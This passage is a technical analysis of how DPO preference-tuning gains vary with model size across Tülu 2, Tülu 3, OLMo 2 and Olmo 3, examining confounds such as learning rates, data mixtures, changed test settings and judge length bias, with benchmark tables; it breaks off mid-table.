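GPT-4o judged the preference data for both the 8B and the 70B models, so the judge is unlikely to explain differences between sizes. The choice of judge also made little difference in a trial on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, where models trained on labels from five different judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

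On-policy data is harder to keep constant across sizes. In these pairs, one answer comes from the Tülu SFT model and the other from the pool. An 8B model's answer will presumably lose to a strong pool model's more often than a 70B model's would. DPO would then push the 8B model towards other models' answers more often, and more often reinforce what the 70B model already does. Using the same answers at every size would remove this difference, but the data would then be on-policy for at most one size.

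### Tülu 3

The 8B and 70B preference mixtures share 251,519 pairs, at least by source. These make up 93% of the 8B mixture and 75% of the 70B one. The 70B mixture adds 82,783 pairs with WildChat prompts that Ai2 had not used in SFT. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The 8B mixture adds 19,890 pairs called Persona IF (instruction following).

Ai2 made the Persona IF pairs from prompts with a checkable constraint of the same types as in IFEval. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax the constraint, and an answer to the relaxed version became the rejected answer to the original. In Lambert and colleagues' mixing experiments at 8B, adding these pairs lowered the average score from 62.27 to 61.99 but raised the IFEval score, so they kept the pairs. Both sizes also trained on about 76,000 other pairs with constraints, but the 8B model's DPO data included pairs aimed at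 IFEval that the 70B model's did not, which could make the 8B model's IFEval gain larger.

For the 405B model, Lambert and colleagues link to a third mixture without describing how it differs from the other two. A difference in DPO gains between 70B and 405B could therefore come from the data as well as from size.

The learning rate also changes. Lambert and colleagues write that they lowered it and increased the batch size at 70B, following common practice for SFT, but their table of final settings lists a batch size of 128 at both sizes. If the table is right, one epoch takes about 2,120 updates at 8B and 2,612 at 70B. Optimizers of the kind usually used for finetuning, such as Adam, make updates roughly proportional to the learning rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move each parameter:

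$$2{,}120 \times 5\times10^{-7} \approx 1.1\times10^{-3}, \qquad 2{,}612 \times 2\times10^{-7} \approx 5.2\times10^{-4}$$

By this measure, DPO could move the 70B model's parameters only half as far as the 8B model's, even though the 70B model trained on more pairs. At 405B, the doubled batch size halves the number of updates per pair, so with as many pairs as the 70B mixture, the figure would be $2.6\times10^{-4}$, a quarter of that at 8B. These figures show that the recipe allowed less parameter movement as the models grew, but not that the larger models trained too little, because the same distance in parameters need not change the answers of two networks equally.

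Lambert and colleagues deliberately trained larger models with what they call a "lighter touch", in line with earlier Tülu and Llama models. They also tuned the training setup less at larger sizes. They tested most data mixtures at 8B, ran a small search over learning rates at 70B, and did little tuning at 405B because of the cost.

### OLMo 2

The OLMo 2 base models also differ in training data and learning rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B model was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13B model on 5.6 trillion and the 32B model on 6.6 trillion. The larger models saw fewer tokens per parameter, about 206 at 32B compared with 580 at 7B. The peak learning rate in pretraining was $3\times10^{-4}$ at 7B, $9\times10^{-4}$ at 13B and $6\times10^{-4}$ at 32B.

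The 32B model also has a different attention design. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones through many parallel units called heads. In the smaller models, each head stores its own summary of the earlier tokens. The 32B model uses grouped-query attention, in which 40 heads share eight sets of summaries to save memory. The 32B model has the same hidden size as the 13B (5,120 numbers per token) but 64 layers instead of 40.

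Pretraining ends with a shorter phase that Ai2 calls mid-training, on better data and with a learning rate that falls to zero. Here the amounts differ again:

- The 1B model had one run of 50 billion tokens.
- The 7B model is an average of three such runs.
- The 13B and 32B models each average three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

The mathematics data appears once in the 50-billion-token mixture, twice in the 100-billion one and four times in the 300-billion one. It includes the GSM8K training questions and synthetic variants. The larger base models were therefore trained more on grade-school math problems before post-training. This could raise their scores after SFT and leave less room for improvement in later stages.

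Differences in post-training do not follow model size. The 7B and 13B models share an SFT mixture, while the later 1B and 32B models share a revised one that is 8% smaller. For the revised mixture, Walsh and colleagues removed examples that mention training cutoff dates, because they had noticed models inventing such dates. They also kept synthetic mathematics problems only when a majority of five generated solutions agreed on the answer. For SFT data, the fairest comparisons are between 7B and 13B and between 1B and 32B. The reinforcement learning algorithm also differs between these pairs but not within them.

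Ai2 built the preference data separately for each size, using the same four criteria and the same GPT-4o judge. The 7B set has about 367,000 prompts and the 13B set about 378,000. Their prompt sources are the same, except that the 13B set also includes 10,794 WildChat prompts with constraints. The on-policy answers in each set came from development versions of the SFT model of that size. For the 32B model, Walsh and colleagues also applied the new SFT filters to the chosen answers.

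The DPO learning rates fall from 7B to 13B and then rise to their highest value at 32B, but they come from searches over different ranges. At 7B and 13B, Walsh and colleagues tried five rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$. The 7B model did best at the top of that range, so a higher rate might have been better. At 32B, the search went up to $2.5\times10^{-6}$ and the best rate was $2\times10^{-6}$, twice the highest value tried on the smaller models. Some of the 32B model's DPO gain might therefore come from a better search.

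The post-trained 7B and 13B models also come in two versions. Ai2 retrained them after finding that the first versions, labelled "Preview", split text into tokens by slightly different rules from their base models. Anyone rerunning tests should avoid the Preview checkpoints.

### Olmo 3 and delta learning

For Olmo 3, Ai2 changed how it makes preference pairs. It used delta learning, a method Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, which pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. For the Think models, Ai2 took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. This method doesn't require a judge to rank the answers, because a model about fifty times larger will nearly always write the better one.

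The method works because DPO only compares the two answers with each other. The chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one in ways worth learning, such as making fewer reasoning errors, even if it is no better than what the trained model can already write. Geng and colleagues found that answers from a 3B model paired with answers from a 1.5B model were enough to bring an 8B SFT model up to the level of Tülu 3 8B.

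The same two models write the answers in the preference pairs for both the 7B and the 32B Olmo, which makes the two sizes easier to compare. But one of those models, Qwen3 32B, is more than four times the size of the smaller Olmo and the same size as the larger one, so its answers probably contain more that is new to the 7B than to the 32B.

The 32B model also had its own SFT dataset, grouped-query attention and a third more preference pairs than the 7B. Its base model was trained on slightly fewer tokens overall than the 7B base, but on twice as many in the long-document phase (100 billion against 50 billion). The Instruct models may differ less, since Ai2 reportedly used the 7B recipe for the 32B.

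### Changed test settings

Developers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before a test question. Lambert and colleagues changed the number of examples for the 405B model on three tests and left out two others:

| Test | Examples at 8B and 70B | Examples at 405B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 5 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 15 | 3 |
| BigBenchHard | 3 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 6 | Not reported |
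| DROP (reading comprehension) | 3 | Not reported |

They omitted TruthfulQA because its scoring needs the probabilities of fixed answers, which their testing software could not provide at 405B.

Changing the number of examples in the prompt could change the measured gain from a training stage, unless it affects the scores before and after that stage equally. Examples show the model which format to use, and a checkpoint that already follows formats well needs them less. Comparisons between the 405B gains and those at other sizes are therefore safer on tests whose settings stayed the same, such as MATH, GSM8K and IFEval.

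DPO raised the average score less at 405B than at the smaller sizes, but the two tests missing at 405B, TruthfulQA and DROP, explain little of the gap. Over all twelve tests, the gains were 4.1 points at 8B and 3.6 at 70B. Over the ten tests that all three sizes share, they were 3.9 at 8B, 3.4 at 70B, and 2.1 or 2.2 at 405B, depending on rounding.

A less visible problem affects the two smaller models. Lambert and colleagues publish two sets of BigBenchHard scores for the same checkpoints, both described as using three examples:

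| Where the scores appear | 8B, SFT to DPO | 70B, SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with other developers' models | 69.7 to 68.7 (−1.0) | 82.6 to 84.8 (+2.2) |
| Comparison of development tests with unseen tests | 67.9 to 65.8 (−2.1) | 82.7 to 81.8 (−0.9) |

In the first set, DPO appears to help the 70B model with reasoning puzzles and harm the 8B model. In the second, it appears to harm both. Changing the measurement scale doesn't affect whether two effects have opposite signs, but changing the test can.

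MMLU scores have a similar problem. The 8B SFT checkpoint scores 65.9 in the comparison with other models but 62.1 in the table of SFT results. Subtracting the second figure from the DPO score of 68.7 gives a gain of 6.6 points instead of 2.8. The two scores used to calculate a training stage's gain should come from the same table or, better, from a fresh run of the test.

### Forced and tuned differences

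Some differences between sizes were unavoidable or would have been expensive to avoid. Ai2 tuned others for better scores, and a few exist only because it trained some models later. The tuned differences belong in a comparison where the recipe is retuned for each size, but all of these differences confound a comparison meant to hold the recipe fixed.

| Difference | Reason | False size effect it could create |
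|---|---|---|
| On-policy answers written by different models | Forced by the method | Either direction |
| Doubled batch size at 405B (Tülu 3) | Forced by the number of processors | SFT and DPO seem to change the largest model less |
| Lower DPO learning rate at 70B and 405B (Tülu 3) | Tuned at 70B, barely tuned at 405B | DPO seems to change large models less |
| Persona IF pairs only at 8B (Tülu 3) | Tuned | DPO seems to help small models more on IFEval |
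| Highest DPO learning rate at 32B (OLMo 2) | Tuned, over a wider range | DPO seems to change the largest model more |
| More mathematics in mid-training at 13B and 32B (OLMo 2) | Chosen along with longer mid-training | Later stages seem to help large models less in mathematics |
| Filtered SFT data at 1B and 32B (OLMo 2) | Later training date | Irregular, since the smallest and largest models share it |

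The learning rate is the most serious of these differences because it can affect every test at once. A lower learning rate during DPO could lead to smaller improvements, and also to smaller side effects such as longer answers or fewer refusals of harmful requests. The 10,794 extra prompts for OLMo 2 13B are a much smaller concern because they make up under 3% of its preference data, and any effect should show up mainly on IFEval.

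In Tülu 3, the DPO learning rate falls as model size increases, while in OLMo 2 it is highest for the largest model whose rate appears in the table. In Tülu 2, it stays the same across sizes. The learning rate is a plausible explanation if DPO gains shrink with size in Tülu 3 but not in OLMo 2, and a less likely one if they shrink in both.

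## Preference tuning gains by model size

DPO raised scores on open-ended chat tests at every size in Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, except for the smallest Tülu 2 model on MT-Bench. On other tests, the average gain shrank with size in Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 but grew with size in OLMo 2. In the tables for each model family, each cell gives the gain from the DPO stage in points, followed by the score before DPO in parentheses.

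### Tülu 2

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | +11.2 (73.9) | +10.6 (78.9) | +8.5 (86.6) |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | −0.03 (6.30) | +0.30 (6.70) | +0.40 (7.49) |
| MMLU | +0.3 (50.4) | −0.1 (55.4) | +0.5 (67.3) |
| GSM8K | +0.5 (34.0) | +3.5 (46.0) | −1.5 (73.0) |
| BigBenchHard | −3.0 (48.5) | −0.1 (49.5) | −2.4 (68.4) |
| HumanEval | +3.1 (36.9) | −0.1 (49.0) | +0.4 (68.5) |
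| TydiQA | −1.9 (46.4) | −13.5 (53.2) | −17.8 (53.6) |

The AlpacaEval gain from DPO seems to shrink as the models grow, but the 70B model already won 86.6% of its comparisons before DPO, so it could gain at most 13.4 points, compared with 26.1 for the 7B model. Comparing odds instead of percentage points accounts for this difference. At 7B, DPO raised the odds from 2.83 wins per loss to 5.71, an odds ratio of 2.0.

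| Size | Win rate | Wins per loss | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% to 85.1% | 2.83 to 5.71 | 2.0 |
| 13B | 78.9% to 89.5% | 3.74 to 8.52 | 2.3 |
| 70B | 86.6% to 95.1% | 6.46 to 19.41 | 3.0 |

Measured by odds ratio, the effect of DPO grows with model size. An odds ratio of 2.0 would have taken the 70B model to only 92.9%, a gain of 6.3 points instead of the actual 8.5.

Neither trend is certain. The 70B gain is 2.7 points smaller than the 7B gain, with a 95% interval of ±4.8 points, assuming no correlation between checkpoints on the 805 prompts. The 70B odds ratio is 1.5 times the 7B one, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.3. This interval is calculated on the log scale, where each win rate $p$ contributes a variance of $1/(np(1-p))$ and $n$ is the number of prompts. After DPO the 70B model lost only about 39 comparisons, so a few different verdicts would change its odds noticeably.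 The safest conclusion is that DPO improved chat a great deal at all three sizes, but we can't tell from these win rates whether it helped one size more than the others.

MT-Bench suggests that larger models gain more from preference tuning, though it has only 80 conversations. In the category scores that Ivison and colleagues publish, the 7B model gained 0.25 in writing and 0.32 in roleplay but lost 0.95 in mathematics, which cancelled those gains and left its average unchanged. Mathematics also fell by 0.80 at 13B but hardly changed at 70B (−0.05). The 70B model's largest improvement was in reasoning, from 5.50 to 7.00. Each category has about ten conversations, so the category scores are weak evidence at most.

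The changes on MMLU, GSM8K, BigBenchHard and HumanEval are small and have no consistent trend with model size. This fits Ivison and colleagues' conclusion that DPO does not significantly change these capabilities.

The trend looks clearer in their printed averages, which change by +1.6 at 7B, +0.1 at 13B and −1.7 at 70B after DPO. Each average covers seven tests, leaving out MT-Bench and counting ToxiGen as 100 minus the percentage of toxic replies. The average for the 7B model after DPO is printed as 56.3 but should be 57.1. The other five averages are correct.

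| Average DPO gain | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tests, as printed | +1.6 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Seven tests, recomputed | +2.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Without TydiQA | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Without TydiQA and ToxiGen | +2.4 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

The correction makes the decline with size steeper, but most of the decline comes from TydiQA. Without that test, DPO raises the 70B model's average score. ToxiGen, on which the 7B model had much more room to improve, accounts for part of the remaining decline. With both tests removed, the 13B model gains slightly more than the 7B model, and the 70B model still gains least.

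### The loss on TydiQA

In Tülu 2, the effect of DPO differed most between model sizes on TydiQA, the multilingual reading test. The 70B model lost more than nine times as many points as the 7B model, and fell from the best score of the three sizes to the worst.

Ivison and colleagues used mostly English SFT and preference data, with no explicitly multilingual data. They think that DPO probably pushes answers in other languages further from anything the model has trained on, and that adding multilingual data at both stages might help.

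This is a reasonable explanation for a fall. It doesn't explain the pattern by size, because all three models trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Something else must have made the missing languages matter more at 13B and 70B. Other TydiQA scores from the same paper help to narrow it down:

| Model | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 51.2 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| Tülu 2 after SFT | 46.4 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
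| Tülu 2 after DPO | 44.5 | 39.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 49.2 | 54.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 22.7 | 32.1 | 44.4 |

Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant built from the same base models, loses less multilingual ability in post-training as model size increases. It scores 28.5 points below its base model at 7B, 24.4 below at 13B and 18.2 below at 70B. Tülu 2's growing loss therefore comes from its recipe, or from how that recipe interacts with size, rather than from size alone.

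QLoRA is LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the base model. When Ivison and colleagues used it for SFT on the same data mixture, scores fell by about two points at every size, compared with 4.8, 3.3 and 9.0 points for full SFT. The same English-heavy data can therefore lower scores by very different amounts depending on how training changes the network. Although this comparison concerns SFT and not DPO, it makes the losses hard to attribute to the data alone.

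The scoring rule could also be responsible for some of the loss. The measure of word overlap that Ivison and colleagues used is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Suppose the correct answer has two words. A reply of exactly those words scores 1. A correct eight-word sentence containing them has $P = 0.25$ and $R = 1$, and scores 0.4. A model that switches from short phrases to full sentences could lose more than half its score without understanding any less. DPO lengthened AlpacaEval answers more at 13B and 70B than at 7B, which fits the pattern of the TydiQA losses, although nobody has shown that the same thing happened on TydiQA. Counting how often the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply would separate the two explanations, and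 the checkpoints are public.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues added 100,000 SFT prompts and 32,210 preference prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection. But they evaluated only in English, so their scores cannot show whether the addition prevented the loss at 70B or 405B.

### Tülu 3

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +21.1 (12.4) | +23.3 (26.3) | +19.4 (30.4) |
| IFEval | +8.3 (72.8) | +0.5 (82.1) | +2.6 (82.4) |
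| MATH | +10.5 (31.5) | +8.6 (53.7) | −3.5 (63.4) |
| GSM8K | +8.1 (76.2) | +2.4 (91.1) | +0.6 (93.6) |
| TruthfulQA | +9.3 (46.8) | +12.2 (55.7) | Not reported |
| MMLU* | +2.8 (65.9) | +4.4 (78.9) | +2.2 (84.4) |
| BigBenchHard* | −1.0 (69.7) | +2.2 (82.6) | +0.8 (88.0) |
| PopQA* | 0.0 (29.3) | −2.3 (48.6) | −0.3 (55.7) |
| DROP | +1.2 (61.3) | −3.1 (77.2) | Not reported |
| HumanEval | −2.3 (86.2) | −0.5 (92.9) | +1.5 (95.7) |
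| HumanEval+ | −2.8 (81.4) | +1.1 (87.3) | +0.6 (93.3) |

An asterisk marks a test whose prompt had a different number of solved examples at 405B. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with stricter checks.

DPO raises the chat score by about the same number of points at all three sizes. Measured by odds ratios, the effect shrinks with size (3.6, 2.8 and 2.3), whereas in Tülu 2 it grew. After DPO, the 70B and 405B models have almost the same length-controlled win rate (49.6% and 49.8%), although the 405B model was four points ahead before DPO.

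IFEval and GSM8K gains are much larger at 8B than at the other sizes. The IFEval gain is 7.8 points larger at 8B than at 70B, with a 95% interval of about ±6.7 if the checkpoints' results are uncorrelated, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. It could easily explain the 2.1-point difference between the 70B and 405B gains. Training on the Persona IF pairs, which the 70B model did not use, may have added to the 8B gain.

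On MATH, by contrast, the 70B model gained nearly as many points as the 8B model and removed a larger share of its errors (19% against 15%), but the 405B model's score fell by 3.5 points. That fall is larger than the ±1.9 points that the choice of the 5,000 questions would explain, and the test settings were the same at every size. It could still be specific to one training run, or to the separate preference mixture that Ai2 used at 405B. RLVR later more than made up the loss.

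The fall in the MATH score at 405B accounts for most of that model's lower average gain. Across the ten tests that all three sizes share, the average gains are 3.9, 3.4 and 2.2 points with MATH and 3.1, 2.9 and 2.8 without it.

Over all twelve tests, preference tuning adds 4.1 points at 8B and 3.6 at 70B. GSM8K and IFEval account for the larger gain at 8B. Without those two tests, the gain is larger at 70B (about 4 points) than at 8B (3.3 points). A lucky SFT seed may also have lowered the measured gain at 70B by raising the starting score.

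### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 (2.4) | +17.7 (10.2) | +26.8 (11.5) | +27.2 (16.9) |
| IFEval | +16.6 (50.5) | +6.1 (66.9) | +11.6 (68.6) | +11.4 (72.4) |
| MATH | +0.9 (13.2) | +5.0 (25.3) | +5.7 (29.5) | +10.9 (35.9) |
| GSM8K | +6.9 (52.1) | +8.0 (74.6) | +6.0 (76.3) | +7.3 (78.4) |
| TruthfulQA | +4.3 (42.1) | +7.4 (48.6) | +6.8 (57.1) | +12.2 (61.3) |
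| MMLU | +3.5 (36.4) | −0.3 (61.1) | −0.1 (68.0) | +1.9 (76.1) |
| BigBenchHard | +0.2 (32.8) | +1.5 (49.6) | +1.5 (59.9) | +0.5 (69.7) |
| DROP | +0.7 (33.8) | +0.6 (59.6) | +0.2 (71.3) | +0.3 (77.2) |
| PopQA | −0.4 (12.7) | −0.1 (23.6) | −0.4 (29.4) | +1.0 (35.4) |
| Average, with safety | +3.7 (36.9) | +4.5 (51.4) | +5.4 (56.6) | +7.1 (61.7) |

The average gain from preference tuning nearly doubles from 1B to 32B, but AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the increase. On the other nine tests, the average gain grows only at 32B. It is 3.3 points at 1B, 3.0 at both 7B and 13B, and 4.8 at 32B.

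The AlpacaEval 2 gains are also weak evidence that DPO has more effect on larger models. Most of their growth with size is what one would expect from the larger models' higher starting scores. The 1B model started at 2.4%, where even a large improvement in the odds of winning adds few points. DPO multiplied the odds by 4.3, 3.4, 4.8 and 3.9 across the four sizes, with no trend. If it had multiplied every model's odds by exactly 4, the gains would have been 6.6, 21.0, 22.7 and 28.0 points, close to what Walsh and colleagues measured.

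The difference between model sizes is more likely to be real on MATH. The trend also appears in the odds ratio, which rises from 1.08 at 1B to about 1.3 at 7B and 13B and 1.57 at 32B. The 0.9-point gain at 1B is too small to distinguish from no gain. TruthfulQA gains are also largest for the largest model with a score, in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. But DPO helped with grade-school math problems about equally at every size of OLMo 2.

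Olmo 3 allows only one size comparison, between 7B and 32B. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Think models gained at each stage of training, and that preference tuning improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide. The Instruct models are better for comparing sizes, because Ai2 lists one preference dataset for Instruct and separate ones for the two Think models. But their chat gains would not be fully comparable with those in OLMo 2, because Ai2 adjusted the preference data to favour concise answers. Percentage points would also be a poor scale for late gains in the Think models, whose scores can approach the maximum. The finished Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on MATH, while OLMo 2 32B Instruct scores 49.2 in the same comparison.

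### Why the averages move in opposite directions

The published averages for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 cover different tests, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. All seven models have scores on eight tests: AlpacaEval 2, IFEval, MATH, GSM8K, MMLU, BigBenchHard, PopQA and the safety score. The table orders the models by their average on these eight tests before DPO.

| Model | Average before DPO | DPO gain | DPO learning rate |
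|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.7 | 3.9 | Not listed |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50.7 | 4.6 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.7 | 5.9 | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3 8B | 56.4 | 5.5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 59.8 | 7.3 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Tülu 3 70B | 69.7 | 4.2 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3 405B | 73.2 | 2.5 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 results are consistent when arranged by starting score. Gains first rise with starting score, then fall as scores near the top of the scale. The OLMo 2 models are mostly in the range where gains rise, while the Tülu 3 series begins near the peak. Models of different sizes with similar starting scores gain similar amounts. Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B differ fourfold in size but started within five points of each other on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval. They gained 10.5 and 10.9 points respectively on MATH, 8.1 and 7.3 on GSM8K, and 8.3 and 11.4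 on IFEval.

Starting scores therefore explain much that might otherwise seem to be an effect of size. Larger models usually start higher, but starting scores also depend on the base model and the SFT data, so an 8B model from one family can start level with a 13B or 32B model from another.

A ceiling effect is a convincing explanation for the GSM8K results, since the two larger Tülu 3 models answered over 91% of questions correctly before DPO. It is less convincing for IFEval, where Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models score about 88% at 70B and 405B. This shows that Tülu 3 had room to improve by about six points, but it gained only 0.5 at 70B. A ceiling effect cannot explain the fall on MATH from 63.4% to 59.9%.

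Differences in learning rate could produce a similar pattern. OLMo 2 32B has the highest rate in the table and the largest gain, while the two largest Tülu 3 models have the lowest rate and two of the three smallest gains. The rates aren't strictly comparable between the two model families, because Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 also provides some direct evidence against this explanation. Lambert and colleagues tried two rates at 70B with their best preference mixture, and the average score was 74.35 at $2\times10^{-7}$ and 71.14 at $5\times10^{-7}$, the rate used for the 8B model. With an earlier mixture the higher rate did better, 72.74 against 71.17. These were single runs from an older SFT checkpoint, but they give no reason to think that the 70B model would have gained more from the final mixture at the 8B rate. There was no comparable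 search at 405B, so learning rate remains a possible explanation there. It also remains possible for OLMo 2 32B, whose jump on tests other than AlpacaEval coincides with the doubled learning rate.

Preference pairs written mostly by weaker models might also limit the gains of large models, as Lambert and colleagues suspected of UltraFeedback at 70B. This doesn't seem to have held back OLMo 2 32B, which gained the most of any model here from a pool of GPT-4o and open models of 34B or less. But OLMo 2 32B was still well below GPT-4o in ability. The 405B model was much closer to the strongest available models, so the argument could apply more strongly to it.

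The scores give little support to a general rule that DPO helps larger models either more or less than smaller ones. The gain from DPO grows with size in OLMo 2 up to 13B mainly because the models start near zero on AlpacaEval 2, and the smaller gain at 405B is mainly due to a drop on MATH. The extra gain at 32B is harder to dismiss, but size is only one possible cause.

### Gains on unseen tests

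To check for overfitting to the development tests, Lambert and colleagues paired five of them with held-out tests of the same skills. Of the held-out tests, GPQA has hard science questions, AGIEval has questions from admission and qualification exams, and IFEval-OOD is the variant of IFEval with 52 new constraints. BigCodeBench covers programming, and DeepMind Mathematics covers mathematics.

| Development test and unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
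|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GPQA | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| BigBenchHard and AGIEval | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| MATH and DeepMind Mathematics | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval and BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| IFEval and IFEval-OOD | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.3 |

DPO helped the 8B model more on the development tests and the 70B model more on the unseen tests. This reversal is weak evidence that the larger model learned more general skills, because it depends on BigCodeBench, for which Ai2 used a subset of only 148 tasks. Without that benchmark, the unseen gains average 3.0 at 8B and 1.5 at 70B.

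The instruction-following results carry over better. The 8B model improved on both IFEval and IFEval-OOD, while the 70B model showed no real improvement on either, so the difference between the two sizes extends beyond IFEval's own constraints. The lack of Persona IF pairs in the 70B model's preference data could still explain this difference.

The large MATH gains, however, hardly appear on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test, at either size. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, and attribute most of this to formatting. MATH often requires formulas to be written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation. Their models tended to use LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics too, where it disrupted the reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss answers. DeepMind Mathematics may therefore understate how much mathematics improved. Still, a gain of 8 to 10 points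 on MATH is poor evidence of an equally large gain in mathematical ability, and differences in MATH gains between sizes are also poor evidence of equally large differences in ability gains.

Ai2 also tested OLMo 2 at 7B, 13B and 32B on unseen benchmarks, which it had not tuned for, with MMLU-Pro (a harder, ten-choice version of MMLU) in place of the programming test. The average DPO gains are 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5 points, so they grow with size on these tests too. AlpacaEval 2 isn't among them, so its low starting scores can't explain the growth. Again, the difference between 7B and 13B is small and most of the increase comes at 32B. MMLU-Pro scores rose by 3.4, 3.6 and 7.0 points, and DeepMind Mathematics scores changed by −1.3, −1.7 and +1.1. DPO appears to have helped the 32B model more than the two smaller ones. Retraining the 13B model with the 32B model's learning rate would take little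 compute and would help show how much of that difference is due to size.

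## Response length after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

DPO improved chat scores at almost every size, but the language models that judge chat tests tend to score longer answers higher. If DPO lengthens answers more at one size than at another, differences in win rate between sizes can come mostly from length rather than quality.

### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues published the average length of each Tülu 2 model's AlpacaEval answers:

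| Size | After SFT | After DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | +189 (15%) |
| 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | +380 (37%) |
| 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | +403 (40%) |

They give no unit, but the numbers are almost certainly characters. They list 2,041 for GPT-4 Turbo, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 363 words for that model's AlpacaEval answers. That is 5.6 characters per word including spaces, which is normal for English. In tokens, 363 words would be only about 500.

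The percentage growth in answer length rises with model size, but the final lengths are almost equal. The growth differs because the SFT models start at different lengths. Before DPO, the 7B model wrote 237 more characters per answer than the 70B model, and afterwards only 23 more. Training on the UltraFeedback preference pairs may move every model towards about 1,400 characters, so models with shorter answers lengthen them more.

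Zephyr-Beta is good evidence that the preference data doesn't fix response length. It used the same preference dataset and DPO settings as Tülu 2, but a different 7B base model and different SFT data. Its answers average 2,721 characters, nearly twice as many as Tülu 2 7B's. The DPO loss also has no target length. It only compares the two answers in a pair, and the reference model keeps the result close to what the SFT checkpoint already writes. At most, the pairs might bring models with similar SFT training to similar lengths.

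Even that weaker version looks doubtful in the measurements by Hu and colleagues, who tested the same six checkpoints and counted words:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 203.6 | 282.9 | +79.3 (39%) |
| 13B | 192.6 | 277.0 | +84.4 (44%) |
| 70B | 184.3 | 267.2 | +83.0 (45%) |

Here DPO adds about 80 words to responses at every model size. The gap in length between the 7B and 70B models narrows only slightly, from 19 words to 16. The percentage increase rises slightly with size, mostly because the larger models start from shorter answers.

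The two sets of measurements are least consistent for the 7B SFT model. The ratio of characters to words is 6.1 for that checkpoint and between 5.1 and 5.5 for the other five. If its ratio were about 5.4, like those of the two larger SFT models, its answers would average 1,100 characters instead of 1,248, and DPO would have lengthened them by 30% instead of 15%.

A few extremely long answers could explain the discrepancy. Ivison and colleagues let the models write up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 33,000 characters. One answer that repeated itself up to the limit would add about 40 characters to an average over 805 prompts, so four such answers would be enough. This is a guess, but comparing median lengths would test it, because a few extreme answers barely change a median.

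The identical figure of 1,414 for the 13B and 70B models is also suspicious. Hu and colleagues found that those two models differed by 10 words, or about 50 characters. The tie could be a coincidence or a copying error. Published lengths can differ by about 50 characters even for the same model. Ivison and colleagues list 1,090 characters for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows 1,140 on the public leaderboard.

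DPO clearly lengthened Tülu 2's answers at all three sizes, but the evidence that it lengthened them much more in larger models depends heavily on one doubtful number.

### How length affects the verdict

When two answers differ in length by more than 30 characters, the GPT-4 judge used for Tülu 2 picks the longer one 68% of the time and human annotators pick it 64% of the time, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. Always choosing the longer answer matches the majority of annotators in 62% of cases, close to the 66% for a single annotator. The documentation cautions that the crowd workers who served as annotators often put style above accuracy, so their preference for length may not reflect what users need.

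Longer answers can also win because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge its own answers against altered versions. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, while asking for more detail raised the win rate. Extra length seems to help mainly when it adds information. A large model that adds 80 words of useful material could therefore gain more than a small model that adds 80 words of padding, and the difference would not be entirely due to bias.

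To estimate how much of the DPO gain depends on length, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. They then compared each Tülu 2 answer with a reference from its own band. The table shows the DPO gains, in percentage points, against the ordinary references and the length-matched ones.

| Size | Ordinary references | Length-matched references | Share remaining |
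|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% |
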